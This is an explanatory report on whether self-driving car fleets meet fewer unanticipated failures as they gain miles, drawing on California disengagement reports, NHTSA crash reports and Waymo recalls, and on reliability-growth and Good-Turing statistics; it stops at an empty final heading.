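# Disengagement and crash rates of self-driving cars as evidence on whether rare failures die out

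## What do disengagements, crashes and recalls measure?

In a self-driving car, software does the driving, using data from cameras and other sensors. Google began developing one in 2009, and the project became Waymo, which has carried members of the public in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report their crashes since 2014. No other AI system that acts in the physical world has such a long public record of encountering unexpected situations.

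The record of disengagements, crashes and recalls bears on a general question about automation, which is whether a system that becomes more capable meets fewer situations its designers didn't prepare for, or meets them in new places. Engineers can study a failure, change the software and update every car in the fleet, so the number of unsolved situations should fall as the miles add up. But a company with a better system rarely keeps it on the same streets. It opens in another city, lets the cars onto freeways or allows them out in heavier rain, and each step brings situations the cars had not met before. Failures per mile could therefore fall while new kinds of failure keep appearing.

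Three public records offer evidence, though none counts surprises directly. They are the disengagement reports that California collected from companies testing self-driving cars there, and the crash reports and recall filings that go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. road safety regulator.

### Levels of automation and the limits of a service

Engineers and regulators grade driving automation by the levels in *J3016* (2021), a standard from SAE International. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both at once, but the human must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upward the system does all of the driving, at least in some circumstances. If something goes wrong, a Level 3 system asks the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime, while a Level 4 system must be able to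 handle the problem without a human. *J3016* gives the example of a car in a city centre that develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions, and none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

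A Level 4 car is only Level 4 inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the system is approved to drive. A fleet that keeps to slow, dry streets will have few failures mainly because those conditions are easy, so any figure about these cars is hard to interpret without knowing the domain.

In California, companies must test self-driving cars first with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and can take control at once, and then with that seat empty, before they can apply to deploy them. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that each stage of testing takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles. A rider-only mile is one driven with no human driver in the car, with or without passengers. Remote staff may still help by responding to the car's requests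 for information or suggesting a path. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the 2026 rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines this as remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a distant human steers or brakes. Removing the safety driver changes how mistakes appear in the data, because a mistake that would often have ended in a takeover may instead end in a crash, leave the car stopped in the road, or go unrecorded.

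Five companies appear often in the record:

- Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and went on to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, among other cities.
- Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, and its parent stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.
- Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel.
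- Nuro started with small driverless delivery vehicles and now offers its driving system to other companies.
- Tesla sells Level 2 systems to the public, and on September 3, 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a fixed steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

### Surprises, and why they differ from crashes

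Most driving consists of a few situations that come up again and again. The long tail is the many other kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the risk. A flooded lane on a fairly fast road is one example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car encountered one on April 20, 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. Waymo narrowed its operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads where such flooding was likely.

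A surprise is a situation that the system handled wrongly because its designers had not anticipated it or had not tested for it adequately. The situation need not be rare. School buses are common, and Waymo's cars did stop for them, but in some circumstances the cars set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This fault led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The designers had anticipated school buses but apparently had not tested enough of what might happen after the car stopped.

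A novel failure is a surprise of a kind not seen before in that fleet, and any later failure of the same kind is a repeat. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. That is the earliest event in the chronology of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and it was a novel failure if nothing like it had happened before. Five more such events in Phoenix on April 19 were repeats. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes under construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo put these events in the same recall, but someone who regards a missed sign and a misread row of cones as different mistakes would count two novel failures where the filing has one defect. Any count of novel failures therefore depends on how finely one sorts them.

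The construction-zone filing describes at least thirteen entries into closed roadway but mentions no collision, so a surprise does not always lead to a crash. Some crashes also involve no surprise. If an inattentive driver runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi's system has done nothing wrong. Other crashes are harder to classify. If a robotaxi brakes sharply for a drifting plastic bag and the car behind hits it, a table of crashes would show only a rear-end collision. Only a description of the moments before the impact would reveal that the automated system made the first mistake.

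### The three public records

The records differ in who has to report, in what sets off a report, and in whether the number of miles comes with it.

| Record | Who reports | What triggers a report | Are miles included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Companies with a California testing permit | The system hands over, or the test driver takes over, because of a failure or a safety concern | Yes, for each car and each month |
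| Crash reports under the Standing General Order | Manufacturers and operators on NHTSA's list | A crash above a set severity, with the system in use at some point from 30 seconds before it | No |
| Recall filings | The manufacturer | A decision that a defect affects safety | No |

Companies filed disengagement reports once a year until California ended them in April 2026. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required each company to describe the cause of every disengagement in plain language and to state the type of road and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. The reports also included the miles driven, so anyone could calculate a rate, which neither federal record allows by itself.

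The disengagement rate excluded commercial driverless service, because the duty to report came with a testing permit. Within testing, an unexpected event was recorded only if the system detected a failure or the driver stepped in, so a car could misread a junction, get through it unharmed and generate no report. The rate could also overcount failures, because companies judged for themselves whether safety had required a takeover, and a nervous test driver will take over more often than a relaxed one. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that stakeholders wanted a different measure, to avoid overreporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. A high rate could therefore result from a poor system, a difficult route or a careful company.

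**Crash reports.** NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The latest version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be in a reportable crash without touching anything, if its braking or steering contributed to a collision between others. A company cannot leave out a crash just because the system switched off in the 30 seconds before impact.

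For cars at Level 3 and above, a company must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the expected damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report any damage if the robotaxi hits another vehicle or damages itself with no other vehicle involved, but not if another driver lightly bumps the robotaxi while it is stopped. The rule for Level 2 systems is narrower and does not require reports for towing or property damage alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that the makers of these systems may not learn of a crash until the owner tells them. Tesla's Level 2 crash counts are therefore not comparable with Waymo's.

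The $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025. Before then, a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a reportable crash, according to IIHS. Its researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. A drop in the raw count after June 2025 may be partly due to the new rule.

Companies have good reason to comply, since a violation can cost up to $27,874 a day. But they do not have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars drive, and NHTSA does not adjust its published counts for either. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, but IIHS found that other companies do not, and concluded that outsiders cannot tell how common those companies' crashes are.

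A company may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. A reader would need these parts most to tell a surprise from bad luck. The record also leaves out any surprise that ends without a collision.

Recalls come closest to a list of unexpected failures, because each describes something the system did wrong. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, the manufacturer must file a report within five working days after it or NHTSA determines that a defect affects safety. A failure alone does not require a filing. The remedy for a robotaxi is usually new software or a limit on where it may drive, so the cars need not go to a workshop.

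The date of a recall does not reliably show when the problem began. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flooding recall four days after the event that prompted it, but decided on the construction-zone recall on June 8, about eight weeks after the first entry in Phoenix. The number of vehicles recalled is roughly the size of the fleet that carried the affected system, so it does not show how often the failure occurred. The flooding recall covered 3,791 vehicles and describes a single incident, while the construction-zone recall covered 3,871 and followed more than a dozen. The filings contain no mileage, so a reader cannot calculate a failure rate from them. Recalls also leave out any surprise that the company judged too minor to be a safety defect, including any that its engineers quietly corrected in a routine update.

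Some serious surprises can go unrecorded in all three measures. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Driverless cars had been driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without a crash, the federal order requires no crash report. California's disengagement rule did not apply to cars in commercial service, and a recall follows only if somebody decides that the behaviour is a defect. The car may even have been working as designed, because SAE International accepts stopping in the lane of travel as one way for a Level 4 system to make itself safe. California's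 new rules partly fill this gap by requiring reports on driverless cars that become immobilized. For test fleets, the California DMV also asks whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or came to rest on rail tracks. Commercial fleets had until September 30, 2026 to file their first quarterly reports (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

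## What would a shrinking long tail look like in the numbers?

Even a perfect log of surprises, with the date and mileage of each, would be easy to misread. Surprises can become rarer per mile but more numerous per year, because a growing fleet drives more miles each year. New kinds can also keep appearing on unchanged streets because the cars had not yet driven far enough to encounter them. Engineers who test machines and ecologists who count species faced these problems long before robotaxis existed, and their mathematics gives a standard for judging the self-driving record.

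### The reliability growth curve

Engineers commonly run a new machine until it fails, repair the cause and run it again. If the repairs work, the gaps between failures get longer. In the usual formula, the expected number of failures after n miles is λn^β, where λ (lambda) sets the overall level and β (beta) sets how the failure rate changes with mileage. The failure rate after n miles is the slope of that curve, λβn^(β−1) failures per mile. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), a manual page for statistics software, gives the same formula with time in place of miles.

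When β is 1, total failures grow in proportion to miles and the failure rate stays constant. The rate falls if β is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. At β = 0.5, doubling the total miles cuts the rate by 29%, and halving the rate takes four times the miles.

*Power law (Duane) model*, part of an engineering handbook from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a typical range for industrial tests that corresponds to a β between 0.4 and 0.7. In its worked example, a system failed ten times in 1,500 hours, with three of the failures in the first 43 hours, and the fitted β is 0.48. By the end of the test, the estimated time between failures had reached 310 hours, about twice the average for the whole test. But the 80% confidence interval ran from 158 to 549 hours, so although ten failures were enough to show improvement, they were far too few to show how much. Some kinds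 of driverless car failure have happened far fewer times than that, such as the single incident that led to Waymo's flooding recall.

NIST's *NHPP power law* lists the assumptions behind the curve, including that engineers keep introducing improvements throughout the test. Once they stop, the failure rate stays constant, however far the car drives. Progress also slows because less probable failures tend to appear later and take longer to find and remove, as *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, explains.

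For any β above zero, the total grows without limit. Other growth curves level off, including some that Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, considered for California's disengagements. Such a curve assumes that the faults eventually run out, so anyone who fits one has already assumed that rare failures die out.

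### The Good-Turing estimate of missing mass

A new kind of failure and the tenth repeat of an old one count the same in the growth curve. Judging the long tail therefore also requires the missing mass, which is the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it by dividing the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, called singletons, by the total number of events.

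Suppose a company has logged 40 surprises of 12 kinds. Six kinds have appeared 12, 8, 5, 4, 3 and 2 times, and the other six have appeared once each. The estimated missing mass is 6/40, or 15%.

If we take each of the 40 surprises out of the log in turn, 34 still have another of their kind among the remaining 39. The other six are singletons, so 15% of the surprises would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest of the log. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007), a survey of the mathematics of counting species, shows that the rule is right on average when the events are independent and the odds fixed. In a log this small, chance alone could move the estimate by six or seven percentage points.

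The 15% is the probability that a given surprise is of a new kind, so working out how often new kinds appear also requires the surprise rate. If surprises come once every 100,000 miles, a new kind appears about once every 670,000 miles. The 15% also doesn't measure how many kinds remain, which could be ten fairly rare ones or ten thousand extremely rare ones.

Like any count of novel failures, the estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the log. If the two surprises filed under one heading turn out to have different causes, the log has eight singletons and the missing mass rises to 20%, even though no new failure has occurred on the road. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) encountered this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities first into 44 states and then into 78, by the sensor's tilt and the vigour of the movement,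 more of the data fell into states with few examples. With still finer states, about 95% of the probability lay in those with fewer than five examples. That figure probably reflects the sorting as much as the movements. But Pal and colleagues are right that a heavy tail can leave large gaps even when conditions in use match those in training, and a company can miss those gaps if it watches only for changes in conditions.

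### How fast new kinds appear

How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on how rare the rare kinds are. A common assumption is a power law, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−a), with a above 1 so that the probabilities can add up to one. With a = 2, the second most common kind occurs a quarter as often as the most common, and the tenth a hundredth as often. A smaller a means a heavier tail.

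After n events, the i-th most common kind should have appeared about n × i^(−a) times, up to a constant factor. That number drops below one at about i = n^(1/a). The cars will have met most kinds more common than that and few of the rarer ones. The number of distinct kinds seen therefore grows roughly as n^(1/a), and the number of new kinds per event falls as n^(1/a − 1). Gnedin and colleagues prove this for large n. They also show that the share of kinds seen exactly once approaches 1/a. With a = 2, that share is half, as in the log of 40 surprises.

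Miles can stand in for events if the cars meet these situations at a steady rate per mile. Waymo (2024) reported over 22 million rider-only miles through June 2024, and according to Waymo the total reached 271.3 million through June 2026, about 12.3 times as many. With a = 2, the number of kinds seen would grow to about 3.5 times its earlier level (the square root of 12.3), and new kinds per mile would fall to about 28.5% of their earlier level. The value 2 is only an illustration. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay for the driving-technology company Mobileye, describes a = 2 as a moderate tail and uses 1.25 for a heavier one.

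| Exponent a | Kinds seen, 22 to 271 million miles | New kinds per mile at the end, compared with the start | New kinds per year if total miles double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (heavy tail) | 7.5 times as many | 61% | Rise 74% a year |
| 1.5 | 5.3 times as many | 43% | Rise 59% a year |
| 2 | 3.5 times as many | 28.5% | Rise 41% a year |
| 3 (light tail) | 2.3 times as many | 19% | Rise 26% a year |

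The last column shows why news about robotaxis can get worse even when the cars do not. Suppose a fleet with a = 2 has met 100 kinds of surprise in its first 25 million miles, and its total mileage doubles each year. It will have met 141 kinds at 50 million miles, 200 at 100 million and 283 at 200 million. The number of new kinds per year rises from 41 to 59 to 83, while the number per million miles falls from 1.7 to 1.2 to 0.8. Waymo's 12-fold growth in the two years to June 2026 was much faster than a yearly doubling, so we should expect the yearly count of odd incidents to rise even if the tail is shrinking. The count would start to fall only once the fleet's growth had slowed enough.

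A falling rate of new kinds is also weak evidence of good engineering. Gnedin and colleagues show that when the odds of each kind are fixed, the number of kinds grows more slowly than the number of events, whatever the shape of the tail. A fleet that never received a software update would still meet fewer new kinds per mile over time, because it would already have met the common ones, even if it kept failing at them.

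If engineers permanently fixed each kind of failure after it first appeared, every failure would be of a new kind, and the total would follow n^(1/a), which is a reliability growth curve with β = 1/a. NIST's industrial range would then correspond to an a between about 1.4 and 2.5. If the fixes are incomplete or late, repeat failures push the fleet's total above this curve.

A system that learns from examples may need to see a rare kind of event far more than once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analysed a simple neural network trained mostly on examples of one common kind, which has two equally correct answers. The remaining examples are of many rare kinds. A rare kind with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps, and each appearance moves the network in the right direction. Meanwhile, the common examples add random noise that grows with the square root of T. For the signal to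 outweigh the noise, T has to grow as 1/p², so a kind ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps. With a = 2, cutting the total probability of unseen kinds to a tenth takes 100 times as many events, but doing the same for unlearned kinds takes 10,000 times as much data. The network is highly simplified, and Mobileye sells methods meant to get around the problem. Still, the result is a reason to treat the n^(1/a) curve as optimistic for a company that relies on collecting more miles.

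### Where the calculation breaks down

These formulas assume fixed odds, an unchanged system and independent events. A growing robotaxi service violates every one of those assumptions.

A new city brings its own kinds of surprise and its own odds of meeting each kind. Suppose a fleet divides its miles equally among ten cities that have no kinds in common. With a = 2, it would meet about 3.2 times as many kinds as it would driving the same total distance in one city, although each city would still show the expected falling curve. If the company grew only by adding such cities, the total number of kinds it met would rise in proportion to its miles, as if β were 1. Real cities surely share many kinds, but how many can be determined only from the data.

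A software update can fix old faults and introduce new ones. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that an improving trend does not mean that every update is an improvement. A forecast fitted to past failures will not reflect a bad update until new failures occur, but a passenger's safety depends on the current version. Zhao and colleagues accept such forecasts for planning tests but reject them as proof of safety. Their own method assigns a separate, unknown failure rate to each new version or city, and uses evidence from the old one only to the extent that there is reason to think the new one is safer.

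Updates also distort the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose an update fixes the most common kind of failure, which accounts for 12 of the 40 in the log. Six other kinds appear only once, so removing those 12 failures raises the estimated share of future failures that will be of a new kind from 15% (6/40) to 21% (6/28). The share rises even though the cars have improved and meet new kinds no more often than before. Anyone who tracks that share should therefore also track new kinds per mile.

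Events in a fleet are rarely independent, because all the cars run much the same software and one odd situation can cause several of them to fail in a day, as happened to seven Waymo cars at coned-off freeway lanes in the Bay Area. If seven such repeats of a known kind of failure were added to the log of 40 as separate events, the estimated missing mass would drop from 15% to 13%, even though the company would have learned nothing about the kinds it had yet to see. Counting the burst as one event would be safer.

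### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued for years that companies cannot make self-driving cars safe just by driving them and fixing what goes wrong. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two cases in which cars meet a surprise every million miles and are tested for a billion miles. In the first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The cars meet each kind about ten times during testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The cars meet only 1% of the kinds during testing, and after the engineers fix those, a surprise still occurs every 1.01 million miles.

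If the engineers made no repairs until the end of the test, each fleet would log about 1,000 surprises, so the surprise rate alone could not tell the fleets apart. The Good-Turing estimate could, because the fleet with 100 kinds would have almost no singletons, while the fleet with 100,000 would have about 990 and a missing mass of 99%. At Waymo's 271 million miles, a fleet facing 100 such kinds would have met about 93% of them, and a fleet facing 100,000 would have met about 0.3%.

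Koopman called the problem a heavy-tail ceiling in a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, and concluded that cars would have to cope with novelty and also detect when a situation was unfamiliar. More recently, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he added that a surprise need not involve a strange object. For example, a person might be resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker might be holding one up. Both scenes are made of the same familiar parts, but the car should stop and then go in the first and stay stopped in the second. Such combinations are practically endless and the world keeps changing, so he doubts that training will solve the problem in the foreseeable future.

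If he is right, the usual argument for safety has a gap. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, and a kind of surprise that nobody has encountered can't be among them. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, expected that analysis, simulation and testing together would still leave too much uncertainty before launch. They proposed launching on a reasonable, evidence-based expectation of safety, then confirming it through experience on the road.

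The best reply is that the arithmetic assumes each repair fixes exactly one kind of failure. If each repair fixed a hundred related kinds instead, then in the example with 100,000 kinds, the same billion miles would remove about 63% of the risk, and surprises would come every 2.7 million miles instead of every 1.01 million. Developers are trying to make repairs that broad. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI to find rare failures and produce targeted training for them. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation only tests things somebody has thought of. That objection is serious for hand-written scenarios, but weaker if training on invented cases also improves how the car handles cases nobody invented.

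A car can also get through a situation it has never encountered. In his own talk, Koopman described a design in which a complex "doer" drives and a simpler "checker", which engineers can verify by traditional methods, triggers a safety response if the car leaves set limits. A robotaxi can also request help from remote staff. Koopman grants that human drivers usually cope with things they have never seen, and he agrees that companies need only catch enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark over 270 million miles through June 2026. This is the company's own comparison, but a heavy tail of surprises has evidently not prevented a low rate of ordinary injuries. The comparison is much weaker evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a billion miles.

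Koopman replies that these fallbacks work only if the car detects that it is in trouble, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo car that detected floodwater but drove on fits his concern. His argument shows that a large number of test miles cannot prove that the tail is short, but not that the remaining risk is too high. That depends on how many kinds of problem one repair fixes and how often a car handles a new kind safely.

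### What steady shrinkage and regeneration predict

If the long tail were steadily shrinking, lessons would carry over, and surprises per mile would keep falling even as the cars went to new places. If it were regenerating, each new city, season, road type or software version would bring new kinds of failures. The difference would show mainly when one of these changed.

| Measure | Steady shrinkage | Regeneration |
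|---|---|---|
| New kinds per mile in one city under unchanged conditions | Fall | Fall |
| New kinds per mile just after an expansion | Rise a little, and less each time | Jump to about the level of earlier expansions |
| All failures against total miles | β stays below 1 as the service expands | The curve turns upward at each expansion, and β drifts toward 1 |
| A known kind after its repair | Stays away, including in new cities | Returns in a new place or after a later update |
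| New kinds per year in a growing fleet | Can rise | Can rise |

A fleet-wide average can hide a jump in the rate when a new city opens, because the new city at first adds few miles to the total. Separate figures for each city, starting from its opening, are a better test. They could also show an intermediate result, in which the rate jumps at every opening but by less each time. The tail would then be shrinking, but more slowly than the curve for any single city would suggest.

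## What do California's disengagement reports show?

The disengagement reports include mileage, so they are the obvious place to look for a falling rate of disengagements per mile. They cover testing in California from 2014 to November 2025. Each reporting year begins in December, so 2021 here means December 2020 to November 2021.

The earliest figures improved quickly. In the last quarter of 2014, Google's cars went 785 miles between takeovers that called for immediate manual control. A year later they went 5,318 miles, according to a company report quoted by the non-profit Consumer Watchdog. WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* then reported a 75% fall in the overall disengagement rate, from 0.8 to roughly 0.2 per 1,000 miles.

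| Year | Waymo: test miles | Waymo: disengagements | Waymo: miles per disengagement | Cruise: miles per disengagement | Zoox: miles per disengagement | Nuro: miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 1,214 | – | – |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | About 110 | 11,017 | – | 1,923 | – |
| 2019 | Over 1.4 million | About 110 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 5,034 |
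| 2021 | About 2.3 million | 292 | About 7,900 | About 41,700 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 17,060 | About 95,900 | 26,292 | – |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 | None reported | 177,602 | – |
| 2024 | – | – | Below 19,234 | – | Below 60,682 | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 | – | 60,682 | 646 |

A dash marks a missing figure, and Waymo's 2023 mileage covers only cars with safety drivers. Most of these numbers come from press summaries of the DMV's files. Insurance Journal (2018) reported the 2017 rates, and Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, tabulated those for 2019 and 2020. The 2023 figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. For Waymo and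 Zoox in 2025, that article reports only that they did better than in 2024. The 2022 row has the weakest source, a marketing article by the chip company EnSilica titled *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, though the row's Waymo figure is close to the one for 2023.

### Waymo's reversal in 2021

Until 2020 Waymo's record looked like a clear example of reliability growth. Its disengagements then rose from 21 in 2020 to 292 in 2021, according to the news site techyes. Waymo drove much further in 2021, but at the 2020 rate its 2.3 million miles would have produced fewer than 80 disengagements, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

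Waymo attributed the fall to the introduction of a new vehicle. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, a 2022 essay on 4brad, Brad Templeton identified the vehicle as a Jaguar and pointed out that Waymo had also been shifting its operations from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, which is much harder to drive in. An analyst at IDTechEx, a market research firm, attributed the fall to the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts*. Templeton noted that the two effects cannot be separated in the totals because the car and the city changed together.

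Cruise had tested in San Francisco from the beginning. According to IDTechEx, it drove 876,000 test miles in 2021 and averaged about 41,700 miles per disengagement, up from 28,520. So a low disengagement rate was possible on the city's streets, at least for a company that knew them well and may have counted disengagements differently.

The setback was consistent with Waymo (2019), which said that disengagements would occur as the company expanded into new territory or introduced new skills, and that these were a good thing because each one revealed a problem to solve. Waymo's 2021 rate of 0.126 disengagements per 1,000 miles was between its 2017 and 2018 rates, so the new car and the new city together erased about three years of apparent progress. The distance between disengagements more than doubled in 2022 but then grew slowly, and in 2025 it was still less than two-thirds of the 2020 figure.

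By the standards set out earlier, a jump of this size followed by a recovery looks more like regeneration than steady shrinkage. But 2020 is a poor baseline. With only 21 disengagements, the true average could plausibly have been from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. Many companies also paused testing that year because of the pandemic, and the streets were presumably quieter when testing resumed.

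Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, cite the DMV reports as showing that Waymo's miles per disengagement rose every year, from 29,945 in 2020 to 36,908 in 2021, 48,712 in 2022 and 59,996 in 2023. Their mileage for 2021 is about right, but they count 63 disengagements where Waymo reported 292. For 2023 they count 119 disengagements in 7,139,492 miles, but Waymo reported 212, and its test cars drove only 4,858,890 miles, including driverless testing. All the companies together drove 5,801,069 miles with safety drivers that year, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024).

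Elsewhere the paper cites a Waymo safety study of 7.14 million rider-only miles, so that mileage may have ended up in the wrong table. The paper also lists 54 disengagements for Cruise in 2023, although Cruise reported none. The steady rise to 60,000 miles is an error, so the 19% annual improvement that Chen and colleagues calculate from it is unreliable.

### Zoox and Nuro

Miles per disengagement is an unstable measure when disengagements are few. Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, but it had only four disengagements, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 69,000 to 650,000 miles. The apparent decline by 2025, when Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, or about 60,000 miles per disengagement, may therefore be partly luck. The earlier rise from 1,627 miles per disengagement in 2020 to 26,292 in 2022 is too large to be explained by luck.

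Luck can't explain Nuro's worse results either. Its test cars drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024, and 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements in 2025. At the 2024 rate, the shorter distance would have produced about 77. Consumer Watchdog called it frightening that Uber would launch robotaxis with Nuro's technology after these results. The group was also opposing an Uber ballot measure to limit liability for its cars, so it had a reason to make the numbers look as bad as possible. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a new vehicle or harder routes could have raised its rate, much as they may have raised Waymo's in 2021. Or the software may have got worse, since the annual totals fit both explanations.

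### The studies that fitted trends

Several groups of researchers have studied how the disengagement rate changes as cars drive more miles. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) used linear regressions to relate disengagements per mile to total miles driven, with records of over a million miles of testing. According to Zhao and colleagues, Banerjee's group found that the rate fell as miles accumulated over three years, but that manufacturers were still short of their own targets.

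Until December 2017, companies reported only monthly counts of disengagements. They then began reporting exact dates, which allowed Hong and colleagues to model individual events for four companies over the two years to November 2019.

| Company | Cars | Test miles | Disengagements | Fitted rate per 1,000 miles, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | About 0.1 to 0.05 |
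| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | About 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | About 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Their model multiplies the miles a car drove each day by a baseline rate that the whole fleet shares and can change over time. They described the baseline with three standard curves from software engineering and a more flexible curve made of joined segments. They chose between them using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They then refitted the flexible curve thousands of times, giving each car a random weight each time, to see how far the result depended on a few vehicles.

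Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is shaky because all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. The results for Waymo and Cruise are firmer. Hong and colleagues also checked whether some cars were more prone to disengage than others in the same fleet, after allowing for mileage. They found almost no sign of it, as one would expect if the cars run the same software.

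Later reports let us test these curves as forecasts, although Hong and colleagues did not use them this way. If we extend the best standard curve for Waymo to the middle of the 2020 reporting year, it gives about 25,000 miles per disengagement, reasonably close to the actual 29,945. A year later, it gives about 57,000, but the actual figure was about 7,900. The constant rate for Zoox implies about 1,700 miles per disengagement, which was nearly right for 2020 but wrong by a factor of about 15 for 2022. The data did not include speed, test environment or vehicle model, so the curves could not account for changes in them.

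In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They found that the forecasts improved after they corrected each model for its own past errors. They object to using such forecasts as evidence of safety, both because of the danger of a bad update and because a disengagement rate measures the safety driver as well as the car. The rate includes needless takeovers, some prompted only by an uncomfortable ride, and omits dangers that nobody noticed.

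These errors may change as the technology improves. A driver who has watched a car drive well for months is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, and may then fail to take over when needed. That would lower the disengagement rate while making the test less safe. Zhao and colleagues add that publishing the rate gives companies an incentive to improve the number instead of the car. They think a growth model might contribute to a safety argument if a company first removed the needless takeovers from its logs and added the dangers that everyone had missed, but they describe correcting the logs this way as a practical difficulty still to overcome.

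There is some evidence that disengagements initiated by the system and those initiated by drivers follow different trends. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, surveys earlier studies, including one of reports up to 2019 in which system-initiated disengagements fell with experience while driver-initiated ones remained frequent. Drivers initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023, so a curve fitted to such totals mostly reflects drivers' decisions.

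### Why the rate misleads

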